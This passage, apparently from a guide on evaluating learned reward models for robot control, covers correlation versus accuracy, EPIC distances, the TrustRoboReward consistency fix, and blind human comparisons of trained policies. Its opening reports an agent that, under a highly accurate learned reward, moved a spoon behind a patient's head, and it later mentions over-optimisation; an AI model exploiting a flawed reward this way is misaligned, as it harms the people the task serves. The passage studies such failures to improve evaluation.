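A reward can have a high coefficient and still lead to bad behaviour. Without ties, the coefficient equals twice the accuracy minus one. The reward that led the agent to move the spoon behind the patient's head had an accuracy of 97.6 per cent, so it would have scored 0.95 on the held-out pairs. The choice of trajectories therefore matters as much as the formula. Tien and colleagues found this using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded behaviour (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour that the agents learned (0.71 against 0.60).

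The coefficient also needs enough data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether it predicts which trained agents people will prefer in a racing game, and found it reliable only above a certain number of comparisons. The full dataset had 400 comparisons, but the main experiments collected only ten per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

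Some reward models can contradict themselves. RoboReward, for example, rates a robot's progress on video from 1 to 5. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built an improved version by having a larger AI model both rate videos and compare them in pairs. In 20.15 per cent of the pairs, the ratings put the videos in the opposite order to the comparison. The team trusted the comparisons, which matched human judgements better, and changed the ratings as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons put four videos in order from worst to best, and their ratings in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The software replaces the 3 and the 2 with their average, rounded up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5.

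This removed all conflicts from the training data, but the trained model still wasn't fully consistent. On new videos, its ratings and comparisons agreed 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.3 per cent for RoboReward. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.42 for ratings and 0.55 for comparisons, slightly above RoboReward's 0.38 and 0.49. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, and the method assumes that the comparisons are right.

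Wang and colleagues also asked three annotators to judge the results of optimisation. The annotators compared 68 pairs of outputs, one guided by each reward model, and preferred the new model's output in about 69 per cent of pairs. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 80 per cent. The outputs were predicted videos of a robot doing a task, so the comparison did not test whether a robot policy would work in practice.

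### A blind comparison of the finished policies

The best way to measure approval is to have people compare the trained policy with alternatives without knowing which is which. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for this. The team ran six general-purpose robot policies in simulated copies of real scenes. People watched two policies attempt the same task from the same starting position, then said which did better or called it a tie. They had to explain each choice in writing, which made their answers more accurate. A Bradley–Terry fit to the 8,749 comparisons, leaving out ties, ranked the policies and gave a margin of error for each. The simulated results matched real-world results, but the team could only check this on one task with three policies.

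For the walking robot, the alternatives should include a policy trained on a handwritten reward, one that copies the best recordings, and an earlier version of the robot's policy. If judges prefer the earlier version, over-optimisation is a likely cause. The set should also include the clip people originally ranked highest, because only that comparison directly tests whether training preserved what they liked. Software should choose the runs at random, so nobody can pick the best ones, and show them in full from more than one angle. The judges should include people who had no part in designing the reward or choosing the policy, and all judges should be able to say that neither robot is acceptable.

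If people prefer one policy to another 60 per cent of the time, about 200 comparisons without ties would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference. But if all 200 involve the same trained policy, they can't show whether the method would work again, so the engineer should repeat the training several times and spread the comparisons over the resulting policies. The software should also record who gave each answer, because a pooled score can hide a split like the one over the sprint.
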